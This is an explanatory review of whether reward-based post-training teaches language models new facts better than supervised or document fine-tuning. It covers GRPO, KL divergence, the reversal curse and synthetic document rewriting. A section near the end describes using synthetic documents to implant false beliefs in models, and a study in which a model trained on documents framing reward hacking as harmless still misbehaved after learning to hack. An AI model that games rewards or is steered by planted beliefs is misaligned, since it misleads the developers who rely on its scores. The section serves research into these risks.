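# Whether reward-based post-training generalises better than supervised fine-tuning for teaching language models new knowledge

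## How the three training methods work, and what it means to learn something new

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Pretraining on a very large collection of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into one that answers questions and follows instructions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists three methods of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate fixed target answers. In preference fine-tuning, it learns from human judgements about which answers are better, often by reinforcement learning (RL). In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it learns from an automatic check of whether each answer is correct.

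SFT is thus part of post-training, so asking whether post-training beats fine-tuning compares a whole with one of its parts. Experiments can settle a narrower question, whether reward-based post-training, meaning the RL stages, generalises better than SFT. Next-token prediction on documents belongs in the comparison as a third method. Pretraining uses this method, and a developer can resume it at any time on new documents.

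Teaching models new knowledge is of practical interest because they go out of date. *From Memorization to Absorption* (Hou, An and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy as discarding the old model and training a new one on updated data, which is slow and expensive. The alternative, knowledge injection, changes the weights of an existing model so that it holds new facts. Its usefulness depends on whether the model can then use those facts to answer questions that were not in the training data.

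To compare the three methods, suppose a developer wants to teach a model an invented biography from the same paper. Aurelius Vance, born in 1962, is a Canadian marine biologist with a doctorate from the University of British Columbia. He became director of the Pacific Marine Research Institute in 2008.

### The three objectives

Training on documents raises the probability of each token of the text, given the tokens before it. If $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the tokens of a document, $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of documents and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the training minimises the loss

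$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{doc}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big].$$

A token adds 4.6 to this sum if the model gives it a probability of 1 per cent, but only 0.7 if the probability is 50 per cent. The sum includes every token in the text, so in the sentence on Vance's birth, the tokens of "marine" and "is a" count in the same way as those of "1962", which state the fact. This method trains the model to produce "1962" after "Aurelius Vance", but not "Aurelius Vance" after "1962" unless some document puts the two in that order.

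SFT needs pairs of a prompt $x$ and a target answer $y$, for instance the question "What is the nationality of Aurelius Vance?" and the answer "Canadian". It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}}\left[\sum_{t}\log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right].$$

SFT uses the same logarithmic loss as pretraining, but trainers usually mask the prompt, so that only the answer tokens count towards the loss and the model does not learn to write users' questions. According to Lambert, SFT also uses smaller batches and a learning rate (which scales each weight update) one to two orders of magnitude lower. The developers of OLMo 2, an open model, used a peak rate of $3\times10^{-4}$ for pretraining and $10^{-5}$ for SFT. Because the two methods are so similar, people use the terms differently. Hou, An and colleagues apply the term SFT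 to training on both raw documents and question-and-answer pairs, so a result "for SFT" may concern either, and readers have to check the training data to know which.

RL starts from prompts without target answers. The model writes its own answers, and a reward function $r(x,y)$ gives each of them a number. The training maximises the expected reward,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{RL}},\; y\sim P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

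where $y\sim P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ means that the answer comes from the model in training. The reward may come from a second model fitted to human preferences, or from a check against a known result, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the case of Vance's birth year the check would compare the model's answer with "1962". The grader holds the correct year, but the model receives only the number.

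How does a number change the weights? Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, the chapter of his textbook on these algorithms, writes the update common to them in one line. In the notation used above, and for a whole answer, it is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y\mid x).$$

Moving the weights along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y\mid x)$ makes the answer $y$ more likely. The advantage $A$ measures how much better the answer was than average. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

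The SFT update has the same form as the RL update, except that the answer is supplied rather than sampled and $A$ is fixed at 1. The two methods therefore differ in where the answer comes from, whether its weight depends on a score, and whether training ever pushes the model away from an answer. An experiment that compares ordinary SFT with ordinary RL changes all three at once, and usually the number of training answers too, so if RL does better, we can't conclude that the reward was responsible.

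Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the RL algorithm that most of the studies on this question use, computes the advantage by comparison within a group. For each prompt the model writes $G$ answers, called rollouts, with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. The advantage of rollout $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

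Suppose the model answers a question eight times and two answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, it gets 2.65 and the others −0.38, so a rare success has a strong effect. Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, and that a variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division for that reason. If all eight rewards are equal, each equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the reward on that prompt. This is the usual outcome for a fact the model has never seen.

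GRPO also limits the size of each step. The model's weights change while it is still learning from one batch of rollouts, so the algorithm tracks the ratio $\rho_i$ between the probability of a rollout under the current weights and its probability under the weights that produced it. The main term of the objective is then the average over the group of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big),$$

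where the clip function holds the ratio within a narrow band around 1. Once a good answer has become more likely by the factor $1+\varepsilon$, it has no further pull until the model samples afresh.

### On-policy text and the distance from the starting model

In RL, the model being trained is called the policy, and training is on-policy if it uses text that the current policy just produced. Text from people, other models or earlier versions of the same model is off-policy. Lambert warns that work on preference tuning can use "on-policy" more loosely, to include text from a slightly earlier checkpoint of the same model. Even GRPO drifts a little off-policy within each batch, which is why it includes the ratio $\rho_i$.

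Standard RL is both on-policy and reward-based, and standard SFT is neither, but the two properties can be separated. A developer can fine-tune a model on its own correct answers with the ordinary SFT loss, or add a correct answer that the model didn't write to a GRPO group. Mixed designs like these are the best evidence on where any advantage of RL comes from.

The usual measure of how far training has moved a model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same set of answers it is

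$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If the starting model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question half of the time and the trained model does so 90% of the time, the divergence of the trained model from the starting model is 0.37, while that of the starting model from the trained model is 0.51. Because the direction changes the result, the KL divergence is not strictly a distance, though people often call it one.

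Many RL runs subtract a KL penalty from the reward, so that the full objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

with $P_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting model, or reference model, and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. Lambert derives the distribution that maximises this objective:

$$P^{\star}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,P_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

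where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. The best attainable model under this objective is a re-weighting of the starting model. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for any other and $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of about 22,000. An answer that began at 1 per cent ends above 99 per cent. One that began at one in a million ends at about 2 per cent, and that is the ideal case, in which the training somehow finds the answer in order to reward it.

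SFT and RL minimise KL divergence in opposite directions. Minimising the SFT loss is equivalent to minimising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{data}}\,\|\,P_\theta)$, where $P_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the target answers, because the two quantities differ only by a constant that doesn't depend on the weights. The loss is high when the model gives a target answer a low probability. RL with a KL penalty is equivalent to minimising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta\,\|\,P^{\star})$. This divergence is averaged over the model's own answers, so an answer that the model never gives adds almost nothing to it. SFT can therefore train a model to give an answer that was initially very improbable under the model, such as "1962". Whether SFT also teaches the model to use that answer depends on what kind of thing the answer is.

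### Four meanings of "new knowledge"

Studies that claim to teach a model something new have taught different kinds of things: facts absent from its weights, facts stored in its weights that it seldom recalls, rules and skills, and general dispositions. Much of the disagreement in this literature comes from applying results about one kind to another.

A model can give a wrong answer either because it never stored a fact or because it stored the fact but can't recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used the model's behaviour to tell these cases apart. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions on each. They first gave the model the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a direct question. They counted the fact as encoded if the model was right more than half of the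 time on at least one of these tasks. They counted it as known only if the model was right more than half of the time on each of four differently phrased questions without the passage, two in the direct order and two reversed. For example, a model that can say where the rock band Oasis played its first gig may still fail when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3, frontier models at the time of the tests, had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent without first writing out their reasoning. Reasoning before the answer recovered between 40 and 65 per cent of the facts that models had encoded but did not directly know. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded after one success in two tries but as known only after four in four. Wikipedia is also the text that pretraining is most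 likely to have covered. Still, models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, but not when they could choose the answer from a list, which is hard to explain if the fact is missing.

This matters for any study that reports a rise in closed-book accuracy, which is accuracy on questions the model answers from its weights with no document in the prompt. The training may have added the facts, or it may have made stored facts easier to recall. To show that training added them, researchers must first show that the model lacked them. Hou, An and colleagues built one of their test sets, BLANK, from wiki pages created after the end of the model's training data and older passages on which the model had failed every question they tried. The newer pages meet this requirement, but the older passages may not, because the model would also fail questions about facts it had encoded but could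 not recall.

SFT on questions and answers can also raise a score by teaching the model a format rather than new facts. Lambert notes that a base model asked for the capital of France may respond by listing more questions about other capitals. A little SFT teaches it to answer and stop, which raises its accuracy.

Rules are different because they apply to cases the model has never been shown. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones. Who ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday, and where, is an arbitrary fact. If the training text doesn't include it, a model can't work it out from the rest of the text. The fact that 572 is smaller than 120,523 is systematic, so a model that has learned how to compare numbers can get it right without having seen that pair.

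Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define "arbitrary" facts formally. Each prompt $c$ has a set of possible answers $\mathcal{R}_c$, and the correct answer, $a_c$, is drawn uniformly at random from that set, independently of the correct answers to all other prompts. Suppose a model has learned a million people's birthdays perfectly and is given the name of one more person. Because the birthdays are independent, the probability of each date, given everything the model has learned, is still one in 365. No training method can improve on this, because the birthdays the model has learned contain no information about the new one. Under the same definition, they prove that a well-calibrated base model must err at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, they expect such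 a model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

"Generalisation" therefore means something different for facts than for rules. A model that has learned a rule should be able to apply it to new inputs, but a model that has learned Vance's birth year cannot work out his deputy's from it. At most, we can expect the model to use 1962 wherever that year is relevant. Real facts are seldom completely arbitrary, though. A doctorate from a Canadian university makes Canadian nationality a decent guess, and a director appointed in 2008 was probably not born in 1990. If a test set leaves such clues in place, good guesses are counted as knowledge, which is why Calderon and colleagues removed facts with guessable answers.

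Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study both kinds of learning in one mathematical model. They contrast adding two numbers, where a rule is better than a list of all possible sums, with knowing the capital of France, which a network probably has to memorise. In the model, each training example is a random vector $x$ of dimension $d$ with a label of $+1$ or $-1$. For a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the examples, the label follows a hidden rule, $y=\operatorname{sign}(w_\star^{\top}x/\sqrt{d})$, with the same hidden weights $w_\star$ throughout. The remaining share $\varepsilon$ are the facts, whose labels are randomly $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability.

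The paper then measures two errors separately. The memorisation error is the share of randomly assigned labels that the trained network gets wrong when it sees the same inputs again. The generalisation error is the share of new inputs on which it breaks the rule. The training data does not mark which examples are facts, so the learner cannot distinguish them from noise in the rule. For some simple learners, a stronger penalty on large weights improves use of the rule but worsens recall of the facts. Deeper networks reduced this conflict in experiments on images. These systems are far simpler than language models, and the results provide little direct evidence about SFT or RL. But they do show that memorisation is not necessarily a failure, because learning an arbitrary fact means memorising it. The open question is how flexibly the model can use what it has memorised.

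A disposition is a tendency, such as warmth, bluntness, caution or brevity, that shows across many kinds of prompt. Lambert gives the example of a user panicking about a presentation the next day. One model tells the user to practise the slides and stop overthinking, while another acknowledges the stress and then suggests a single quick run-through. The advice is much the same, and neither reply can be checked against a correct answer. Generalisation here means that the tendency appears on subjects far from the training examples, which may or may not be what the developer wanted. Lambert also writes that RL from human feedback "generalizes far better across domains" than instruction fine-tuning, but he is discussing stylistic and behavioural features, so the remark is not evidence about learning facts such as birth years.

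### From the same wording to other subjects

A model can generalise a little or a lot, so a claim that it generalises needs a scale. The tests in use can be roughly ordered, from repeating the training question to asking about subjects not covered in training. In the table, the training question is "In what year did Aurelius Vance become director of the Pacific Marine Research Institute?" and the answer is "2008". Other question-answer pairs in the same style have taught the model his birth year and profession.

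| Test | What changes | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording | Nothing | The training question | 2008 |
| Paraphrase | The words | "When did Vance take charge of the Pacific Marine Research Institute?" | 2008 |
| Reversed question | What is given and what is asked | "Who became director of the Pacific Marine Research Institute in 2008?" | Aurelius Vance |
| Several facts at once | The number of facts to recall | "When was Vance born, what is his profession, and when did he become director?" | 1962; marine biologist; 2008 |
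| Inference from the facts | The answer stands in no training text | "How old was Vance when he became director?" | 46 |
| Changed rules | The procedure to apply | "How old was he then, if a person is one at birth and a year older each 1 January?" | 47 |
| Other subjects | The whole field | Training on mathematics, test on science or planning | – |

Testing with the same wording is in-distribution, because the test cases resemble the training examples. The other tests are out-of-distribution (OOD), but they differ from the training examples in different ways, so the label is of little use unless the writer says what changed. A method may do well on a small shift, such as a paraphrase, and badly on a large one, such as moving from mathematics to planning, or the reverse.

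Reversal is logically trivial but still difficult for language models. A model might fail because it hasn't learned the general rule that one relation is the inverse of another, or because it has learned the rule but doesn't apply it to a particular fact. A benchmark in *Latent learning* (2025) separates these explanations using invented words. The training text includes statements such as "dax are fiercer than fep", which implies that "fep are meeker than dax". It gives both directions for 19,800 of 20,000 such facts, so the model has ample opportunity to learn the rule. The model is then tested on the reverses of the other 200, which the training text leaves out.

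Imperfect recall alone lowers scores on questions that combine several facts. If a model recalls each fact with a probability of 80 per cent, and the successes are independent, it gets two facts right 64 per cent of the time and four facts right 41 per cent of the time. Hou, An and colleagues combine between two and four facts in their multi-source questions, so scores should be lower on these than on single-fact questions even if the model has no difficulty combining facts. Only a larger fall, or a difference between methods with equal single-fact scores, points to such a difficulty.

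Inference requires a step beyond recall. To find Vance's age, the model has to recall 1962 and 2008 and subtract. Hou, An and colleagues give the answer as 46, but without a birthday in the text it could also be 45, and questions written by language models contain a fair number of such ambiguities. A model that fails may have forgotten one of the years or subtracted wrongly. It also matters whether the model can write out a chain of thought before its final answer, which lets it recall the years one at a time and then work with them as text. Otherwise, it has to do everything in a single computation. A method that scores well only with a chain of thought has made the facts retrievable but may have done little to connect them.

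Changed-rule tests measure whether a model follows a new instruction, rather than whether it has learned a fact. In the question about age at birth, the answer "46" shows that a model practised in plain subtraction has subtracted as before instead of following the new instruction. The well-known slogan that SFT memorises while RL generalises comes from tests of this type, and Hou, An and colleagues describe its extension to injected facts as a hypothesis.

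Some studies test models on subjects even further from the training material. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, train models on mathematical problems and test them on twelve benchmarks of general reasoning, including tests of scientific knowledge, action planning and reasoning in several languages. A model that improves on these benchmarks has carried over a way of working through problems, but it has learned no new facts about biology from the mathematics. A good result on this test and a poor one on reversed questions about Vance would therefore not contradict each other.

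### Generalisation and retention

All of these tests concern what the training was meant to teach. Retention is whether the model can still do what it could do before the training, and a severe loss of earlier abilities is called catastrophic forgetting. Lambert distinguishes generalisation, which is whether a model trained on one task can handle unseen variants of it, from retention, which is whether a model trained on a series of tasks keeps its earlier abilities.

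A method can generalise well but retain poorly, or the reverse. One model might answer every question about Vance, forwards and backwards, but become worse at French or programming. Another might answer "2008" only when the question is worded one way and be otherwise unchanged, in which case it has forgotten nothing but barely generalised. A small KL divergence from the starting model on ordinary prompts means that the model's behaviour on those prompts has changed little. This is evidence about retention, but it does not show that the model can use a newly taught fact.

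Better generalisation and less forgetting are easiest to confuse when the test covers subjects other than the one trained on. Suppose two models train on mathematics, one by SFT and one by RL, and the RL model then scores ten points higher on a science benchmark. The RL model may have gained ten points from the mathematics training, or its score may have stayed the same while the SFT model's fell by ten. Telling these apart requires the starting model's score on the same benchmark.

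Sometimes training is meant to make a model lose an old answer. Hou, An and colleagues built a second test set, COUNTER, from 252 wiki pages rewritten with names and dates that contradict the model's existing knowledge. For example, the video game *Resident Evil Village*, which Capcom released in 2021, becomes a 2034 release by an invented studio, so the answer "Capcom" counts as an error. The researchers sample several answers to each question and record a failure if any contains the old fact, because a model that usually gives the new answer may still retain the old one.

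## Facts learned by next-token prediction on documents

A language model gets most of its factual knowledge from next-token prediction on documents, so this is the baseline for judging whether reward-based training has any advantage. For example, training on the sentence "Aurelius Vance became director of the Pacific Marine Research Institute in 2008" makes "Pacific" more likely after "Aurelius Vance became director of the", and "2008" more likely after everything up to "in". The sentence doesn't train the model to predict Vance's name from the institute's name, because his name comes first, before anything indicates whom the sentence is about.

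In probability theory, the probabilities in one direction determine those in the other. Suppose a model starts one sentence in a thousand with Vance's name, always follows it with this directorship, and never attributes the directorship to anyone else. By Bayes' rule, his name should then follow the description with probability 1. But a neural network computes its output for each prompt separately, and the loss has no term to make the two outputs agree.

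### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) measured how well a model trained on facts in one order learns them in the reverse order. They had GPT-4 invent people with unique descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", so that no model could already know them. The name always came before the description for 30 people and after it for another 30. Each of these facts appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept its order. A further 30 facts appeared in both orders, to show the model that such statements can be reversed. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on these short documents and tested it with wordings it had not seen.

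When tested in the same order as in training, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name 96.7 per cent of the time for description-first facts. It gave the right description 50.0 per cent of the time for name-first facts, partly because a long description is harder to match exactly. In the opposite order, it scored 0.1 and 0.0 per cent respectively. After a description, the right name was not significantly more likely than a randomly chosen wrong name in any of twelve runs across four model sizes. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the right name and −10.28 for the wrong one.

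More data did not help. With 100 facts in each group and 100 paraphrases of each fact, a smaller GPT-3 model reached 99.9 per cent on the description-first facts but still scored zero in reverse. Yet GPT-3 models of every size could reverse a statement almost without error when it was in the prompt, so they could apply the general rule but did not apply it to facts stored in their weights.

The same asymmetry appeared with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time, even with ten attempts. Training to protect privacy may have lowered the second figure, though base models without such training showed the asymmetry too. These are old models, and many facts occur in both orders in a large pretraining collection, which hides the problem. But in a 2026 replication, described below, Google's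 Gemma 3 still scored close to zero after ordinary fine-tuning on facts in one order when asked for them in reverse.

### A matter of prediction order

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, trace the failure to the order in which training predicts the tokens. For a text of two tokens, the usual objective is

$$\log P_\theta(x_1,x_2)=\log P_\theta(x_1)+\log P_\theta(x_2\mid x_1).$$

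The same joint probability can also be split into $\log P_\theta(x_2)+\log P_\theta(x_1\mid x_2)$, and a text of $D$ tokens can be split in $D!$ ways, one for each order of prediction. Ordinary training optimises only one of these, so a model can predict perfectly in that order and still fail in another. Reversal is one case of this wider problem. A model that has memorised a list of footballers, with each name before the player's details, may invent names when a user asks for players of a given nationality.

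If this account is right, a different training objective should fix the problem, and in simple settings it does. The researchers trained models on pairs of keys and values made of arbitrary tokens. Ordinary training gave 100 per cent accuracy from key to value and 0 per cent from value to key. Adding a copy of each text with all its tokens reversed left value-to-key accuracy at zero, because a reversed "Aurelius Vance" only teaches a model to write "Vance Aurelius". Another objective hides a random share of the tokens, anywhere from almost none to almost all, and trains the model to fill them in from the rest. Over time, the model is trained to predict every part of the text from every other part. This gave 100 per cent accuracy in both directions.

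The benefit shrank on real text. On passages from Wikipedia, a small model trained with the ordinary objective scored 14 per cent forwards and 4.3 per cent backwards, while one trained with random masking scored 11 and 7.9 per cent. The masked objective is harder to learn, which lowered forward accuracy. Mistral 7B, a larger pretrained model, reached 21 per cent forwards after ordinary fine-tuning but only 5.2 per cent backwards, roughly the same as its backward score before fine-tuning.

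In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) used two kinds of masked training to examine whether a model that has learned a fact in both directions holds one fact or two. BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, filled in hidden words. Gemma 3 received a copy of each sentence with gaps in it and had to write out the full sentence. On the invented celebrities, BERT answered 86.4 per cent of reversed questions correctly and Gemma 45.0 per cent. When the researchers repeated the training without ever hiding the entity that answered the reversed question, accuracy fell to zero. Reversal succeeded only if training had made the model predict that entity from the rest of the sentence.

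They also compared the models' internal activations. The activations for a fact and for its reverse lay far apart. Given the difference between the activations for two facts, a linear classifier could not distinguish Gemma's reversed pairs from pairs of unrelated facts. For BERT, its errors were mainly between reversals and other facts about the same entity. This test would miss a non-linear link between the two directions. Still, this evidence suggests that training in both directions is more like teaching a model another fact than improving its grasp of the one it had.

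### Biographies a model can recite but not use

Forward recall can fail too. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, covering birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people, to teach them how to answer, and tested them on the other half. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapted this design because no fact in it follows from another, which separates recall from reasoning.

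Models trained on one biography per person predicted the first token of each detail with over 99 per cent accuracy when they continued the training text. After fine-tuning, they answered nearly every question about the people in the fine-tuning set, but only 9.7 per cent of questions about people held out of that set. Neither a larger model nor 1,350 passes over the data solved the problem. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy on the held-out people rose to 96.6 per cent. Five rewordings with the same sentence order gave 41 per cent, and five shuffles of the same sentences gave 70 per cent.

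To explain this, Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear classifiers to predict each detail from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. In models that had seen one biography per person, the classifier could identify the employer only 2 per cent of the time until just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100 per cent. These models had tied the employer to the preceding text as a whole, including the person's birth date and university, and a question that contains only the person's name doesn't supply that text. In models that had seen five varied biographies per person, the classifiers could predict nearly every detail as soon as the person's name had appeared.

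A model can reach the same low loss using any cue that predicts the next token. When the sentences always come in one order, every preceding detail is a reliable cue, but when the order varies, only the name is present every time. This is probably why shuffling the sentences helped more than rewording them. High accuracy on the training text therefore shows very little about whether a model can answer questions. In Calderon and colleagues' terms, the facts in the single biographies were encoded but not known.

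Varying the training documents can change which cue leads to a target, but it can't add a target that never occurs in them. Berglund and colleagues used 30 paraphrases per fact, and their models still couldn't recall the facts in reverse. Kitouni and colleagues trained ordinary models on similar biographies, and the models named the right person 0 per cent of the time when given a birth date.

### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

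Models can reverse statements in their prompt, which suggests comparing a model's answers to the same questions when the documents are in its prompt and when it has been trained on them. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, scoring which of several candidate answers the model assigned the highest probability.

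When the model had the whole dataset of invented celebrities in its prompt, it answered reversed questions almost perfectly. The fine-tuned model scored near zero, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four names. It always preferred names that had been targets during training, whatever the description. So it had learned which names tend to follow descriptions, and the correct names had never followed one in training.

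The gap was smaller on other tests. With 100 comparisons between invented things ("femp are more dangerous than glon"), putting the comparisons in the prompt still gave better reversals than fine-tuning on them. For syllogisms, the training text contained pairs such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon", and the test was whether the model would conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning brought the model above chance, perhaps because word association alone gives the right answer for some forms of syllogism, but putting the premises in the prompt worked much better.

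A fourth dataset copied the structure of real knowledge about animals and objects but replaced all the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. Here fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may also be trained on text stating that eagles have wings, which gives it another way to infer that eagles are birds. Facts connected to other facts are therefore less prone to the reversal curse than isolated ones. But when the text gave only a category's parent category, both methods had trouble inferring other facts about it.

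The advantage of putting documents in the prompt rather than fine-tuning on them also depends on the model and the material. On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller Gemini model did worse with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words sharply lowered the large model's in-context score. All of these results come from one family of models.

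Lampinen and colleagues then used prompting to improve the training data. They had a language model rephrase and reverse single sentences, turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". They also gave it the whole dataset and had it write out what followed from each document when combined with the others. Fine-tuning on the original text plus these inferences nearly matched the in-context score on the reversed celebrities test and exceeded it on many of the other tests.

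If a document states a fact twice in different words, the second statement is easy to predict from the first, so the loss on it is small and the model learns little from it. Splitting such documents into separate sentences improved their results.

### Rewriting the source at scale

Developers who want to teach a model a small collection of documents now commonly have a language model rewrite the documents many times. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) used 265 articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens, along with four-option multiple-choice questions from a reading test called QuALITY. Their method, EntiGraph, has GPT-4 list the people, places and concepts in a text and then describe how pairs and triples of them are related. This produced 455 million tokens.

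Llama 3 8B answered 39.5 per cent of the questions correctly before training and 56.2 per cent after training on EntiGraph's synthetic text. Training on the original articles alone slightly lowered its score. Training on repeated paraphrases raised it, but by much less per added token. Without this training, the model scored 60.4 per cent when a search system put relevant passages into its prompt, so training on EntiGraph's text achieved about four fifths of the gain from retrieval.

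In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) let the model choose how to rewrite each document. It proposes ways to study the document, such as drawing a timeline, making an analogy or testing itself, and then carries them out. The researchers compared this with other methods, using about four billion words of training text for each, and tested the models on obscure questions answerable from Wikipedia. Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.4 per cent before further training, 15.9 after repeated training on the articles, 25.7 with paraphrases, 47.9 with generated questions and answers, and 66.3 with the best version of Active Reading. The base model scored 65.9 with the right article in its prompt. The articles had been in its pretraining data, so some of the gain may come from better recall of facts it had already encoded.

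On questions about companies' financial reports, which include numerical and logical reasoning, Active Reading scored 26.8 per cent, against 44.4 per cent with the report in the prompt. When the training set grew to 16 times as many Wikipedia articles, recall of the original ones fell substantially. Raising the learning rate thirtyfold and including a larger share of ordinary pretraining text largely restored it. With these changes, an 8B model trained on a trillion generated tokens surpassed the 405B version of Llama 3.1 on factual questions.

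*SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method that does at least as well, with the same seven prompts for every document. The prompts ask for key concepts, a mind map, implications, probing questions with answers, a case study, a discussion between two readers, and a teacher's explanation. The table gives the paper's accuracy figures, in per cent, on questions answered without the source text. SQuAD consists of questions on Wikipedia passages, and MultiHop-RAG of questions that draw on several news articles.

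| Test, model and training tokens | Before training | Paraphrases | Questions and answers | EntiGraph | Active Reading | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, Qwen2.5-7B, 120 million | 31.3 | 86.9 | 89.6 | – | 90.3 | 91.3 |
| QuALITY, Llama 3 8B, 455 million | 39.3 | – | 52.3 | 56.2 | 51.8 | 57.0 |
| MultiHop-RAG, Qwen2.5-7B, 15 million | 60.9 | – | – | 85.4 | 83.3 | 86.6 |
| MultiHop-RAG, Llama 3 8B, 15 million | 73.2 | – | – | 84.3 | 84.4 | 88.4 |

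Several of SPA's leads over other methods are about one point, too small to establish a ranking. Its gain over the untrained model is much larger. On SQuAD, Qwen2.5-7B scored 91.4 per cent with the passages in its prompt, and training on rewritten text closed nearly all of the gap between the untrained model and that score. The training used 4,000 tokens of synthetic text for each token of the source.

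Tang and colleagues also tested SEAL, which uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the documents. The reward is how well a second copy of the model answers questions after training on those documents. SEAL was ahead with a few rewrites per passage, but at 120 million tokens it reached only 74.2 per cent, below plain paraphrasing. Its texts had become repetitive and compressed by a factor of 19, against about 4 for SPA's. This is evidence about using reward to produce training text, since the model being taught still learned by next-token prediction.

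Training on the documents alone is the weakest form of document training, and on QuALITY it made the model worse. Any claim that RL generalises better therefore needs a comparison with a stronger form of document training.

### Documents that implant a belief

Safety researchers use the same technique, which they call synthetic document fine-tuning, to make a model treat a chosen statement as true. A language model writes news articles, textbook passages and commentary that take the statement for granted, and the target model trains on them. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000 documents for each false fact and trained on each document once. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that documents work better if they agree with each other and state the fact directly, and that realism and the apparent authority of the source matter much less. One would expect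 this, since the loss depends only on which tokens follow which.

A model may repeat a statement without relying on it, so these studies need to test how deeply it has learned the fact. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) lists the tests in use. Truth probes are linear classifiers that separate true from false statements using the model's internal activations, and researchers check whether they classify the implanted fact as true. In audits, researchers question the model about the fact over several turns of conversation. Tests of breadth check whether the model reasons from the fact on related subjects.

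Training on documents makes a model's beliefs more resistant to argument than prompting does. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* compares models trained on documents about a false fact with a model trained to adopt whatever facts its prompt contains. The prompt-trained model believed the facts more firmly than an ordinary model with the same prompt, but it gave way under push-back more readily than the document-trained models. However, Lampinen and colleagues found that models make more flexible inferences from facts in the prompt than from facts learned in training.

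Even so, an implanted belief may have little influence on behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in a task. Learning to do this can lead to misbehaviour in other areas. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents (some 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as compatible with good conduct because it helps developers find the flaws. If the model had fully absorbed this idea, learning to hack should not have led it to misbehave elsewhere, but it still did.

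### Where the inferences come from

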